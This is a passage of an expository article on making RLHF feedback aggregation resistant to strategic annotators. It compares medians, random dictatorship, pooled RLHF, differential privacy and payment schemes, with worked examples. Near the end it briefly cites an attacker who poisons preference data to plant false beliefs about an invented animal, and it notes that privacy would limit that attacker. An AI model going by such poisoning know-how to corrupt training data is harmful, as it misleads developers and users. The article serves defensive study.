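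*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* points out another weakness of the median. When a question has a correct answer, the median never gives full weight to the most accurate annotator, even if everyone is honest.

### When one feature comes at the expense of another

The guarantees depend on the assumption that the model can adjust each feature independently. Geometrically, the average feature values it can reach must fill a box (a hyperrectangle).

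Suppose instead that there are only two outputs. Output x has features (1, 0) and output y has features (0, 1), so more of one feature means less of the other. Three annotators have these true weights:

| | Weight on feature 1 (value of x) | Weight on feature 2 (value of y) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The median weights give y a score of 0.7 and x a score of 0.6, so y wins. Annotator 1 prefers x and reports (1.5, 0.5) instead of their true weights, (0.6, 0.5). This raises the median weight on the first feature to 1.5, so x wins and Annotator 1's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Annotator 2 loses 0.8 in utility and can't reverse the result by exaggerating, because their weight is already the lowest on the first feature and the highest on the second.

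The lie works because Annotator 1 wants x to win, and any higher weight on the first feature helps. Their preferences over the median weight are therefore not single-peaked at their true weight of 0.6. If the available feature vectors formed a box, an output with features (1, 1) would also be available. Every median weight is positive, so the model would choose that output whether or not Annotator 1 exaggerated.

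In this example the lie raises total welfare from 2.2 to 2.3. Two of the three annotators prefer x, but the rule selects y when everyone reports honestly. Taking the median of each feature separately can therefore go against the majority's preference as well as reward misreporting.

The usual penalty for straying from the initial model causes similar trouble, even with one feature. Suppose a model has a cautious output with feature 1 and a blunt one with feature −1, initially gives each half the time, and is trained on the median weight with a penalty strength of 1. With weights −1, 0.5 and 2, it gives the cautious output 73% of the time. The annotator with weight 0.5 can report 2, which raises the median to 2 and the share of cautious outputs to 98%. Their utility roughly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48. The algorithm avoids this only because it has no such penalty and goes straight to the extreme.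 (Honesty would be best again if annotators themselves valued closeness to the initial model exactly as the penalty does, since their preferences over the median would then be single-peaked.)

Real features often conflict. An answer can't be both very short and very detailed, and every extra caveat makes it less blunt. A developer could try to define features that don't conflict, but it is hard to see how anyone would check that a large language model can produce answers with every combination of them.

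### Distance from practice

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems about the algorithm but report no experiments. Nobody has shown that it makes annotators more honest or that a language model trained with it performs well.

The need for known features is a serious obstacle. A developer could use the numbers that a reward model computes internally for each output, but there are often thousands of them. With 4,000 features and 1,000 labels per annotator, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 2, so the bound is uninformative when utilities are of order 1. With 10 features it is 0.1, but 10 features leave out most of what people like or dislike about an answer. If the true rewards depend on anything outside the chosen features, the fitted weights are wrong even when annotators are honest.

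Fitting each annotator separately also requires many labels from each one. A contractor who works for months might supply enough, but a user who votes twice a year can't. The developer could pool users into groups and take the median across groups, so that each group counts as one annotator. That would protect the groups from one another, but clicks within a group would still be pooled in the ordinary way, so a member could manipulate them as before.

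Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their bounds to tasks with several steps, which could include whole conversations, but leave non-linear rewards and restricted sets of policies to future work. More than a year later, Huang and colleagues still list non-linear models and deep learning as open directions for strategyproof regression. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF itself approaches a strategyproof vote on each issue if annotators can choose only which output to favour, and not how consistently to favour it.

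## Voting issue by issue and following a randomly chosen annotator

In the example with outputs x and y, taking medians went against the majority and rewarded exaggeration. If the developer had asked the three annotators which output they preferred and followed the majority, x would have won and exaggerating would have achieved nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this idea to a whole model. Their rules combine annotators' votes on the questions the model will face in use, rather than annotators' weights.

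### The impact vector

Treat each question as a prompt with two possible outputs, and let $\alpha_z$ be the features of the first output minus those of the second. An annotator with weights $\theta_n$ values the first output above the second by $\langle\theta_n,\alpha_z\rangle$. If the model gives the first output with probability $p_z$, the annotator's welfare is

$$U_n=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\langle\theta_n,\alpha_z\rangle\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\right]=\langle\theta_n,\psi\rangle,\qquad \psi=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

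where $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over questions according to how often they come up. Subtracting 1/2 means that a model that tosses a coin has a welfare of zero. An annotator's weights are the same for every question, so they come out of the average, and what remains is the model's impact vector, $\psi$.

Two models with the same impact give every annotator the same welfare, even if they answer individual questions differently. Welfare is linear in impact, so a half-and-half mixture of two models gives each annotator the average of the welfare they would get from each. Welfare is not linear in the model's own reward weights, because increasing them pushes the answers towards certainty, until further increases change almost nothing.

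If each $p_z$ could take any value from 0 to 1, the possible impacts would fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Wojtowicz and colleagues' main theorem is that a model that answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities can reach every point inside it and get arbitrarily close to its surface.

### Choosing from a menu that others set

Annotator $n$'s menu is the set of impacts they could bring about by changing their report while everyone else's reports stay fixed, so it depends only on the others' reports. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each annotator their favourite impact from their menu, according to their reported weights.

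To prove this, first suppose the rule is strategyproof. An honest report then gives annotator $n$ an impact at least as good as any other report would, so $n$ gets the best item on the menu. Conversely, suppose the rule always picks $n$'s reported favourite from a menu that $n$ cannot change. A false report can then only give $n$ another item from the same menu, which is no better than their true favourite.

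*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of majority voting, where a voter's menu contains both Yes and No if the other votes are evenly split, and otherwise only the option that is already winning. The principle doesn't produce a list of strategyproof rules, because all the annotators' menus have to lead to the same outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues call finding every such rule a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few fixed options.

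Menus also help explain a rule to the people who use it. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, note that participants in strategyproof systems often misreport anyway, perhaps because they don't see that honesty is best. They propose describing the menu first, then telling participants they will get their favourite item from it.

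### Votes and lots

In issue-by-issue voting, annotators vote for one of the two outputs on each question, and a rule turns the votes into a probability of giving each output. An extra vote for an output must never make it less likely, and an output that everyone votes for must win. Majority rule, a two-thirds threshold, and giving each output with a probability equal to its share of the vote all meet these conditions.

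All these rules are strategyproof because an annotator's welfare is a sum over questions, each vote affects only its own question's term, and an honest vote makes that term as large as the annotator can make it. The rules are also unanimous, meaning that when all annotators have the same weights, the model gets the impact that is best by those weights.

Using vote shares as probabilities is equivalent to random dictatorship, which means picking an annotator at random and answering as they would. The expected impact is the same whether the developer picks one person for the whole model or a new person for each question. The developer can set odds that favour some annotators, as long as the odds are fixed before any reports are seen. Gibbard's theorem on voting rules that use chance shows that few rules besides random dictatorship are strategyproof when preferences can take any form, but the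 other voting rules can also be strategyproof when preferences are linear.

The developer can use one model instead of holding a lottery or keeping a separate model for each annotator. Each annotator's ideal impact lies in the polytope, so the average of these ideals does too. If the average lies inside the polytope rather than on its surface, some model has exactly that impact and gives everyone the welfare they would expect from the lottery.

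The single model can still answer individual questions differently from the lottery. Suppose the only feature is caution, and two equally common questions have outputs that differ in caution by 1 and by 2. If two of three annotators want more caution, the lottery gives the cautious output 67% of the time on both questions. A model with one weight on caution can't do this, because it always favours caution more strongly where the outputs differ more. With a weight of 0.42, it gives the cautious output 60% of the time on the first question and 70% on the second. The shortfall and the excess cancel out in the impact, but a user who only asks the first question gets less caution than under the lottery.

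Allowing random answers makes compromise much easier. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves that when people with linear preferences choose a point on the surface of a solid with no flat parts, every strategyproof and unanimous rule always follows the same person. If the rule may also choose points inside the solid, averaging everyone's favourite points is also strategyproof. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a polytope, because a polytope has flat faces. But a model with few features and a huge variety of questions has an almost round set of possible impacts, and the models on the surface of that set hardly ever randomize their answers. Such a model probably has to answer some questions at random to reflect more than one person's views.

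### Three annotators and an allergy warning

Suppose users ask a chatbot two equally common questions. In one, they request a recipe containing nuts, and the model can leave out an allergy warning or include it. In the other, they ask about quantities, and the model can answer in grams or cups. Each question has its own feature. Annotators 1 and 2 find the warning slightly annoying and value leaving it out at 1. Annotator 3 has a severe allergy and values leaving it out at −10. Annotators 1 and 3 value using grams over cups at 1, and Annotator 2 values it at −1.

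| | Leaves out warning | Uses grams | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total | 0% | 100% | 0 | −0.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Majority on each question | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | −2.25 | −1.75 |
| Random dictatorship | 67% | 67% | 0.17 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.58 |

Both strategyproof rules do worse than tossing a coin. Annotator 3 can't improve the result, because they already vote for the warning and neither rule lets them trade their vote on grams for more influence over the warning.

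Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. In the worst cases, as in this one, a few people care intensely and a majority mildly prefers the opposite. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare under a random dictatorship can grow in proportion to the number of possible outputs, even when people's choices follow a version of the Bradley–Terry model for rankings.

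### When pooled RLHF amounts to a vote

Pooled RLHF turns out to be closely related to random dictatorship. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of clicks on question $z$ that favour the first output. At the best fit, the fitted probabilities $\hat p_z$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[(\mu_z-\hat p_z)\,\alpha_z\right]=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\mu_z-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

The trained model therefore has the same impact as a model that answers each question by copying a randomly drawn click. If annotators always click the output they prefer, $\mu_z$ is a vote share, and pooled RLHF is a strategyproof vote on each question.

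Real annotators, however, do not always click the output they prefer. If the three annotators click honestly under the Bradley–Terry model, Annotators 1 and 2 each click against the warning 73% of the time and Annotator 3 almost never does. Overall, 49% of clicks go against the warning, so the model slightly favours it, and total welfare is 0.09. Because strength of preference now affects the result, Annotator 1 has a reason to exaggerate. Always clicking their preferred output raises Annotator 1's own welfare from 0.03 to 0.12. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every annotator with any influence gains by exaggerating, and that exaggerating more always increases the gain.

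If all three do this, the warning disappears from 67% of the recipes and total welfare falls to −0.58, exactly as under the random dictatorship. In the limit without randomness, honesty is the best choice only because nobody's clicks can become any more consistent. This is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that RLHF is manipulable, because they let annotators click as if they had much larger weights. (Their main example also concerns a different rule, Pessimistic Social Welfare.)

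The gap between pooled RLHF and a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive. But Wojtowicz and colleagues' bound on the gap depends on each annotator's weakest preference. With thousands of questions, nearly every annotator will be almost indifferent about some, so the bound may guarantee very little in practice.

The result also depends on how the developer collects the clicks. Each question must be as common in training as it is in use, and the choice of who labels what must not depend on the answers. For a random dictatorship, each annotator must also supply the same share of the labels on every question. Otherwise, honesty is still the best choice, but an annotator's influence varies by question. If Annotator 3 labelled most of the recipes and few of the other questions, they would largely decide on the warning and have little say about grams.

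The equivalence also depends on the training method. An output with 70% of the clicks must make up 70% of the model's answers, but in the rent-cap example, where $\lambda$ was 0.5, it made up 84%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a model trained purely to maximize reward always gives the more popular of two outputs, however small its lead.

With three or more outputs, such a model follows the Borda count, and voters can again benefit from lying. The voter who falsely ranked A below C and D did so to help B win overall. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the same lie would make the model answer worse whenever a user's question required choosing between A and C. Kim and colleagues also show that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can implement a random dictatorship over several outputs. For example, if half the annotators rank three outputs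 A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if all six rankings are equally common, but then a third of annotators rank B first, whereas none do in the first case.

Finally, the model must be able to represent what people want. A single shared weight couldn't express the preference of the annotator who wanted the model to take a side only on rent caps, so that annotator gained by lying. The features must also stay fixed while the developer trains the weights on top of them, but full fine-tuning usually changes the features too. And the usual penalty on large weights moves the model's impact away from the vote.

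### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied a random dictatorship, with each person equally likely to be chosen, to four datasets of human choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people connected with a food charity chose which recipient should get a donation. In the third, Moral Machine, people chose between two groups of characters in trolley problems. In the fourth, Community Alignment, people in five countries made over 200,000 judgments of language models' responses, and the analysis used 2,387 of these annotators.

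The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each person's choices. They then calculated everyone's welfare, using the same questions as a stand-in for those a model would face in use.

| Domain | Features | Choices per person | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | About 400 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 15 | At least 20 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
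| Food distribution | 7 | 45 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 100 to 500 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the two sides' shares, so 0.60 means an 80–20 split. The last column gives the loss as a share of the best possible total, where coin tossing scores zero. For kidneys, the random dictatorship therefore kept 84% of what a perfectly informed developer could have gained. It would have kept only 66% if every question had split people by the same margin of 0.66 and everyone had cared equally. It did better because the questions on which people agreed accounted for more of the welfare.

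These losses are far smaller than the worst case, though a 42% loss is still large. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against an option, and differed in how much. They disagreed about for or against more often on trolley problems and language model responses. When choices were close to deterministic, the random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly across people than the other models tested. But it left some Community Alignment annotators worse off than coin tossing would have, as did RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare.

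The trolley figure is the least reliable. In a separate check on 200 of those annotators, the fitted weights predicted only 60% of held-out choices and did worse than a coin toss on a standard score that penalizes confident mistakes. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be estimation error. All four figures also depend on reading consistent clicking as a sign of strong feeling, and a strategic annotator would fake that consistency. None of the data came from people with a reason to lie, so the tests can't show whether these rules make anyone more honest. They only measure how much is lost by using the rules when everyone is honest.

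### Leaving a shared model's answers to chance

*Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) proposes, as a thought experiment, electing each member of a legislature by drawing one ballot from their district. Over hundreds of districts, luck largely evens out, and a group with a tenth of the votes can expect about a tenth of the seats. A chatbot that draws a new annotator for each answer has the same advantage. Drawing one annotator for the whole model is more like electing a president by drawing one ballot. Few people would be indifferent between the two methods, although they are equivalent in the theory, which considers only expected welfare.

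The case for following a randomly chosen annotator is strongest where a fixed rule would keep overriding the same viewpoints, a risk *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) warns about. A majority vote on each question overrides anyone who is usually in the minority, while a lottery gives them their share of the answers. Kim and colleagues show that this lottery, known as random dictatorship, also limits organized lying. Even if all members of a group misreport together, they can't raise the chance of their favourite output above the group's share of the population.

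Following a randomly chosen annotator can produce a poor compromise, such as an allergy warning that appears in only a third of recipes. It also makes little sense when a question has a correct answer, because if 10% of annotators are mistaken, the model is wrong 10% of the time. The problem is worse for dangerous requests. If 5% of annotators would let the model help with one, and a new annotator is drawn each time, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting help at least once.

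Developers can use different rules for different kinds of questions. They could follow the vote shares on matters of taste, follow the majority on facts, and require near-unanimity before the model helps with anything dangerous. Each annotator's best choice would still be to vote honestly. Developers would have to check that the trained model respects the threshold on each dangerous question, since matching the average impact doesn't guarantee it. They would also have to decide which rule applies to each question, which gives them a good deal of power. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge the same concern about the settings in their own rules, but point out that RLHF developers already decide whose judgments count when they choose their annotators.

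A single model might not keep the right proportions anyway, because fine-tuning can narrow a model's range of answers even when the reward supports a broader one, as Halpern and colleagues note. As alternatives, they describe sampling from several models or fitting the model to each user. Fitting the model to each user would remove the need to vote on the allergy warning, since the model could include it for Annotator 3 and omit it for the other two. This approach is less suitable when the answer could harm someone other than the person asking.

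## Differential privacy as a limit on what misreporting can gain

Following a randomly chosen annotator removes the gain from lying, but each answer then reflects only one person's view. With differential privacy, the developer instead uses everyone's feedback and adds enough randomness that no one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by more than a small factor. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2006 to protect people whose data go into published results, but it also limits what annotators can gain by lying, whatever they want from the model. Unlike the median algorithm, it doesn't need features that the model can adjust independently.

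### From privacy to incentives

Suppose a training procedure $M$ turns a set of feedback $D$ into a model, using some randomness. Let $D'$ be the same feedback with one annotator's report replaced. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so one annotator can raise a 20% chance to at most 22.1%.

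In 2007, McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that this also limits the incentive to lie. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gives a short proof. Let $u(o)$ be an annotator's utility from outcome $o$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing a lie with an honest report can shrink each outcome's probability by a factor of $e^{-\varepsilon}$ at worst, so

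$$U_{\text{honest}}=\sum_o \Pr[o\mid \text{honest}]\,u(o)\ \ge\ e^{-\varepsilon}\sum_o \Pr[o\mid \text{lie}]\,u(o)=e^{-\varepsilon}\,U_{\text{lie}}$$

and therefore

$$U_{\text{lie}}-U_{\text{honest}}\ \le\ (1-e^{-\varepsilon})\,U_{\text{lie}}\ \le\ 1-e^{-\varepsilon}\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

An ε-differentially private procedure is therefore ε-strategyproof. The developer chooses ε, and so sets the limit on what an annotator can gain by misreporting, whereas with medians that limit depends on how much data the annotators supply. The privacy limit also covers annotators who click honestly and then flip the result, whom Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude.

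McSherry and Talwar's main tool is the exponential mechanism, which picks an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose 1,000 annotators each vote for one of three versions of a chatbot. Versions A and B have 400 votes each, C has 200, and the developer breaks ties in favour of A. If the version with the most votes wins, an annotator who values C at 1, B at 0.8 and A at 0 can raise their utility from 0 to 0.8 by voting for B instead of C. The exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1 gives each version a weight of $e^{0.05 \times \text{votes}}$. The same lie then raises B's chance of winning only from 50% to 51.2%, and the annotator's utility from 0.40 to 0.41. However, the mechanism sometimes picks the wrong version. If A led B by 40 votes, B would still win 12% of the time.

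Many private training methods satisfy only a weaker condition, (ε,δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right side of the definition. By the same argument, the gain is then at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}+\delta$.

When $k$ annotators collude, one can replace their reports one at a time, and each replacement costs another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. No member can gain more than

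$$1-e^{-k\varepsilon}+k\delta$$

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, ten colluders can gain at most 0.095 each, and a hundred can gain at most 0.63 each. Large groups are barely constrained. If all 200 supporters of C vote for B, B wins almost every time and each of them doubles their utility to 0.8.

### One label or one annotator

Most work on private RLHF protects one label at a time. An annotator who supplies many labels is then in the position of a group of colluders. With ε = 0.01 per label, the limit for an annotator with 1,000 labels is

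$$1-e^{-1000\times 0.01}=1-e^{-10}\approx 0.99995$$

which is no protection. To hold this annotator to a total of 0.01, the developer would need ε = 0.00001 per label. Strategyproofness therefore calls for user-level privacy, in which $D$ and $D'$ may differ in everything one annotator submitted.

Some definitions of differential privacy compare datasets with and without a given record, but an annotator who misreports replaces a record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the incentive result uses twice the ε published under such a definition.

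### Randomized response

The simplest way to make labels private is randomized response, a method dating from 1965. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply it to RLHF. Each label stays as it is with probability

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and flips otherwise. A recorded "A" is then $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely if the annotator chose A as if they chose B, which is exactly what the definition allows.

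At ε = 0.1, each label is recorded unchanged with probability α = 0.525, so the recorded labels are close to coin tosses. If 60% of annotators prefer A, only about 50.5% of the recorded labels favour it. The developer can correct this bias by multiplying each label's weight by $1/(2\alpha-1)$, which is about 20, but the random errors grow by the same factor. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, express this loss as a reduction in the effective number of labels from $n$ to $(2\alpha-1)^2 n$.

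| ε per label | Chance a label survives | Correction factor | What a million labels are worth | Most that one false label can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 200 | 25 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20 | 2,500 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.2 | 214,000 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.1 | 819,000 | 0.95 |

If annotators' own devices randomly flip the labels, the developer never sees the original labels, but a dishonest annotator can skip the flipping. Suppose the developer is estimating the share who prefer A at ε = 0.1. An honest vote for A adds 1 to the corrected count on average, while a vote for A that skips the flipping adds 10.5. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that this weakness is general. When privacy is strong, an attacker who controls a small fraction of the users can completely hide what the rest reported. A developer who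 wants to discourage lying should therefore collect the unflipped labels and add the randomness afterwards.

### When noise leaves a lie's average effect unchanged

If an annotator's utility ranges from $a$ to $b$, lying can gain them at most $(b-a)(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, so the limit is proportional to the range. In the allergy example, including a warning changed Annotator 3's utility by 10 and each of the others' by only 1. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.95 for Annotator 3 and 0.095 for each of the others.

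The range can also depend on how the developer uses the noisy labels. Suppose ten annotators say whether they want a more cautious chatbot, and the developer sets caution to the share who say yes. One false answer moves caution by 0.1. With randomized response at ε = 0.1, the false answer changes the chance of a recorded "yes" by only 5 percentage points. But correcting for the noise multiplies this by 20, so the average effect on caution is still 0.1. An annotator whose utility rises in proportion to caution therefore gains as much from lying, on average, as they would without differential privacy.

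This is consistent with the theorem because the corrected share can range from −9.5 to 10.5, rather than from 0 to 1, and 9.5% of that range is 1.9, far more than one annotator could gain. If the developer clips the share to between 0 and 1, the false answer's average effect drops to about 0.012. Clipping reduces the influence of honest answers to the same degree, and about three times in four the result is exactly 0 or 1, mostly by chance.

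With more annotators, clipping makes less difference. If 60% of 1,000 annotators want more caution, the corrected share usually falls between 0 and 1 without clipping. A false answer moves the clipped share by about 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.001 without noise. In this case, the gain from misreporting is small almost entirely because there are so many annotators.

### Lies are nearly optimal too

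The proof works equally well for any report, honest or not. If changing a report hardly affects an annotator's utility, every report is nearly as good as every other. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, prove that under ε-differential privacy any two reports differ in expected utility by less than 2ε, and they object that honesty therefore has no particular advantage.

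Lying can even be the best strategy whatever the others do. In their example, a seller of a digital product can charge 0.5 or 1, and every buyer values the product at slightly more than one of those prices. The seller asks the buyers for their valuations and sets the price with the exponential mechanism. Each buyer who claims the lower valuation makes the lower price a little more likely, so every buyer should claim it. If all of them actually have the higher valuation, the seller gets about half the possible revenue. The annotator who supported C but voted for B had the same kind of incentive, a small gain from misreporting.

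McSherry and Talwar's result is still useful if people mildly dislike lying, or if finding the best lie takes more effort than it is worth. But careful annotation also takes effort, and differential privacy limits what an annotator can gain from it. An annotator with a stake in the model has a reason to read two long answers properly, because their judgment might improve the result. At a user-level ε of 0.1, all their work together can improve their utility by at most about a tenth of its range, and if the effort of reading outweighs that gain, they do better by answering at random. *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) addresses a related problem by combining a private estimate with peer prediction.

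### Adding a mechanism that punishes lying

Nissim and colleagues solve the problem without payments by occasionally running a second mechanism. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes. Each candidate values their first, second and third choices at 3, 2 and 1, and will join whichever funded programme they prefer. A candidate might falsely rank their second choice last to help their first choice get funded.

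The government usually picks a pair with the exponential mechanism, but with probability $q$ it draws a pair at random and assigns each candidate to whichever programme they ranked higher in their report. Honest candidates lose nothing by this, but the liar risks being sent to their third choice if the draw contains only their second and third.

Honesty is strictly the best choice if

$$q\,\tilde p\,\gamma\ \ge\ 2\varepsilon$$

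where $\tilde p$ is the chance that the random draw exposes a given lie and $\gamma$ is the least that an exposed liar loses. With utilities rescaled so that a first choice is worth 1, both are 1/3 here, and $q$ must be at least 18ε. At ε = 0.01, the government would have to ignore the candidates' reports when choosing the pair 18% of the time.

An AI developer could copy this scheme by training ten versions of a chatbot, releasing two, and letting each annotator use their favourite. In the second mechanism, the developer would draw the two versions at random from the 45 possible pairs and bind each annotator to the one their reports favoured. If an exposed liar loses at least 0.05, $q$ must be at least 1,800ε. Because $q$ cannot exceed 1, the scheme is impossible unless ε is below about 0.0006. Nissim and colleagues also bound the welfare lost when $q$ and ε are well chosen. For these numbers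 and a million annotators, the bound is 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a weak guarantee. A more carefully designed draw could lower this bound.

The developer must also be able to bind annotators to a version. A hospital that shares a model might agree to this by contract, but a contractor who never uses the chatbot loses nothing when assigned the wrong version. Also, when two annotators have almost identical tastes, either can report the other's and lose little, whatever the draw. Nissim and colleagues face this problem when people who can live anywhere along a street report their locations to a planner siting schools or other facilities. In that setting, the second mechanism deters only lies above a certain size.

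Random dictatorship would be a poor choice for the second mechanism, even though it rewards honesty without binding anyone. Each of the $n$ annotators has only a $1/n$ chance of being the dictator, so the expected penalty for lying is tiny. To keep the gain from lying below that penalty, the developer would need an ε so low that the private rule would barely respond to anyone's feedback.

Roth describes a way to penalise lying without a lottery. The developer could use everyone's feedback, with differential privacy, to choose a set of model versions, then give each user the one their own feedback favours. A user who lies can hardly change the set but may well get the wrong version. This would suit ordinary users better than contractors, and the developer would have to maintain several versions permanently.

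### What privacy costs in accuracy

The cost depends heavily on whether the developer sees the true labels. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate a linear reward with $d$ features from $n$ labels and derive the extra error that label-level privacy causes:

| Who sees the true labels | Extra error | Example with ε = 0.1, $d$ = 10, $n$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the annotators | $\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$ | 0.095 |
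| The developer as well | $\frac{\text{poly}(d)}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.001 |

The example sets all constants to 1 and uses $d$ for the unspecified polynomial, so only the comparison means much. The ordinary error, without privacy, would be about 0.01. When the developer sees the labels, the error added by privacy shrinks faster than the ordinary error as data accumulate. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, find a similar result for the different goal of picking the best answer to each prompt. Their private algorithm's error falls exponentially with the number of labels, and for large datasets it falls at the same rate as without privacy.

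User-level privacy, the kind that matters for incentives, adds more error. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider $n$ users with $m$ labels each. Randomized response must divide ε among a user's labels, which gives an error of order $d\sqrt{m}/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$. If every user supplies four times as many labels, this error doubles. Their algorithm, AUP-RLHF, instead averages each user's influence on a training step, removes outliers, and adds noise in proportion to the spread of the remaining averages. They put its error at $d\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt m)$, which halves when users supply four times as many labels. That formula presumably omits the ordinary sampling error, because once $n$ exceeds $d/\varepsilon^2$ it falls below the minimum they prove for any algorithm. In their experiments on summarization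 and on controlling the sentiment of a text, AUP-RLHF outperformed other methods with user-level privacy.

Wu and colleagues study training with KL regularization, the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model, when randomized response is applied to each label. They judge the trained model by its reward minus this penalty. With $n$ labels, the shortfall from the optimum is of order $1/[(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2 n]$, and they prove that no algorithm can do better. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 therefore requires about 270 times as many labels for the same shortfall.

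The penalty also provides some privacy. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the formula for the trained model, $\pi_0 e^{r/\lambda}$, is the exponential mechanism with the initial model as a starting point. If the data cover the possible answers well enough, a single answer drawn from the model is differentially private without any added noise. Someone who reads thousands of answers may still learn a lot about the labels. But an annotator's utility is an average over single answers, so privacy for each answer is enough to limit what the annotator can gain by lying.

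For the two hospitals that shared a model, this limit was far above the actual gain. A hospital can change each output's total rating by at most 1, so ε is $2/\lambda$. With λ at 5, ε is 0.4 and the limit on the gain is 0.33, but Hospital 1 gained only about 0.01 by calling output B worthless. With λ at 0.5, the limit is 0.98 and the hospital gained 0.11.

Private training is also practical for fairly large models. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and report no notable loss of quality or training efficiency. They noticed that reversing a label changes a training step along only one direction, which depends on the text and not on the label. Their method, PrivDPO, adds randomness only along that direction by rescaling each example's contribution to training by a random amount. The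 privacy guarantee covers one comparison at a time and weakens with repeated passes through the data. Because the rescaling is unbiased, a false label shifts each training step by as much, on average, as it would without privacy.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects the prompt, both answers and the label, and adds randomness only when fitting the reward model. Later training keeps the guarantee as long as it doesn't reuse the original feedback. Protecting prompts matters when users write their own, as the simulated attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study did. With a user-level guarantee at ε = 0.1, that attacker could have raised the rate of false choices about the invented animal from 5% to only about 5.5%.

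### An incentive guarantee by inference

The private RLHF papers aim to keep annotators' preferences secret, and none of the results above treats annotators as strategic, so the incentive guarantee has to come from McSherry and Talwar's argument. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) explicitly connects privacy to incentives, but for reinforcement learning on data about populations rather than on human feedback. Lee's *Efficient, Private, and eps-Strategyproof Elicitation of Tournament Voting Rules* is closer to what annotators do. Its algorithms find approximate winners under voting rules that depend only on pairwise comparisons, and they are both private and ε-strategyproof.

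AUP-RLHF satisfies user-level (ε,δ)-privacy for labels, so an annotator who cares only about the trained model can gain at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}+\delta$ of their utility range by lying. For methods that protect single labels, ε must first be multiplied by the number of labels the annotator supplies. Even at the user level, a setting that is adequate for privacy may do little to discourage lying. Many privacy researchers would consider ε = 1 strong, but an annotator can still gain up to 63% of the range by lying. The actual gain may be far smaller, as it was for Hospital 1, but then the number of annotators or the training method keeps it small rather than the privacy guarantee, and the developer has to establish that separately.

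## Charging participants for their effect on others

Differential privacy discourages lying by reducing the effect of every report, including honest ones. With an externality payment, reports keep their full effect on the model, but each annotator pays for the loss their report causes the others. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which was developed in papers from 1961, 1971 and 1973. A familiar example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the runner-up.

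### Why the charge makes honesty the best choice

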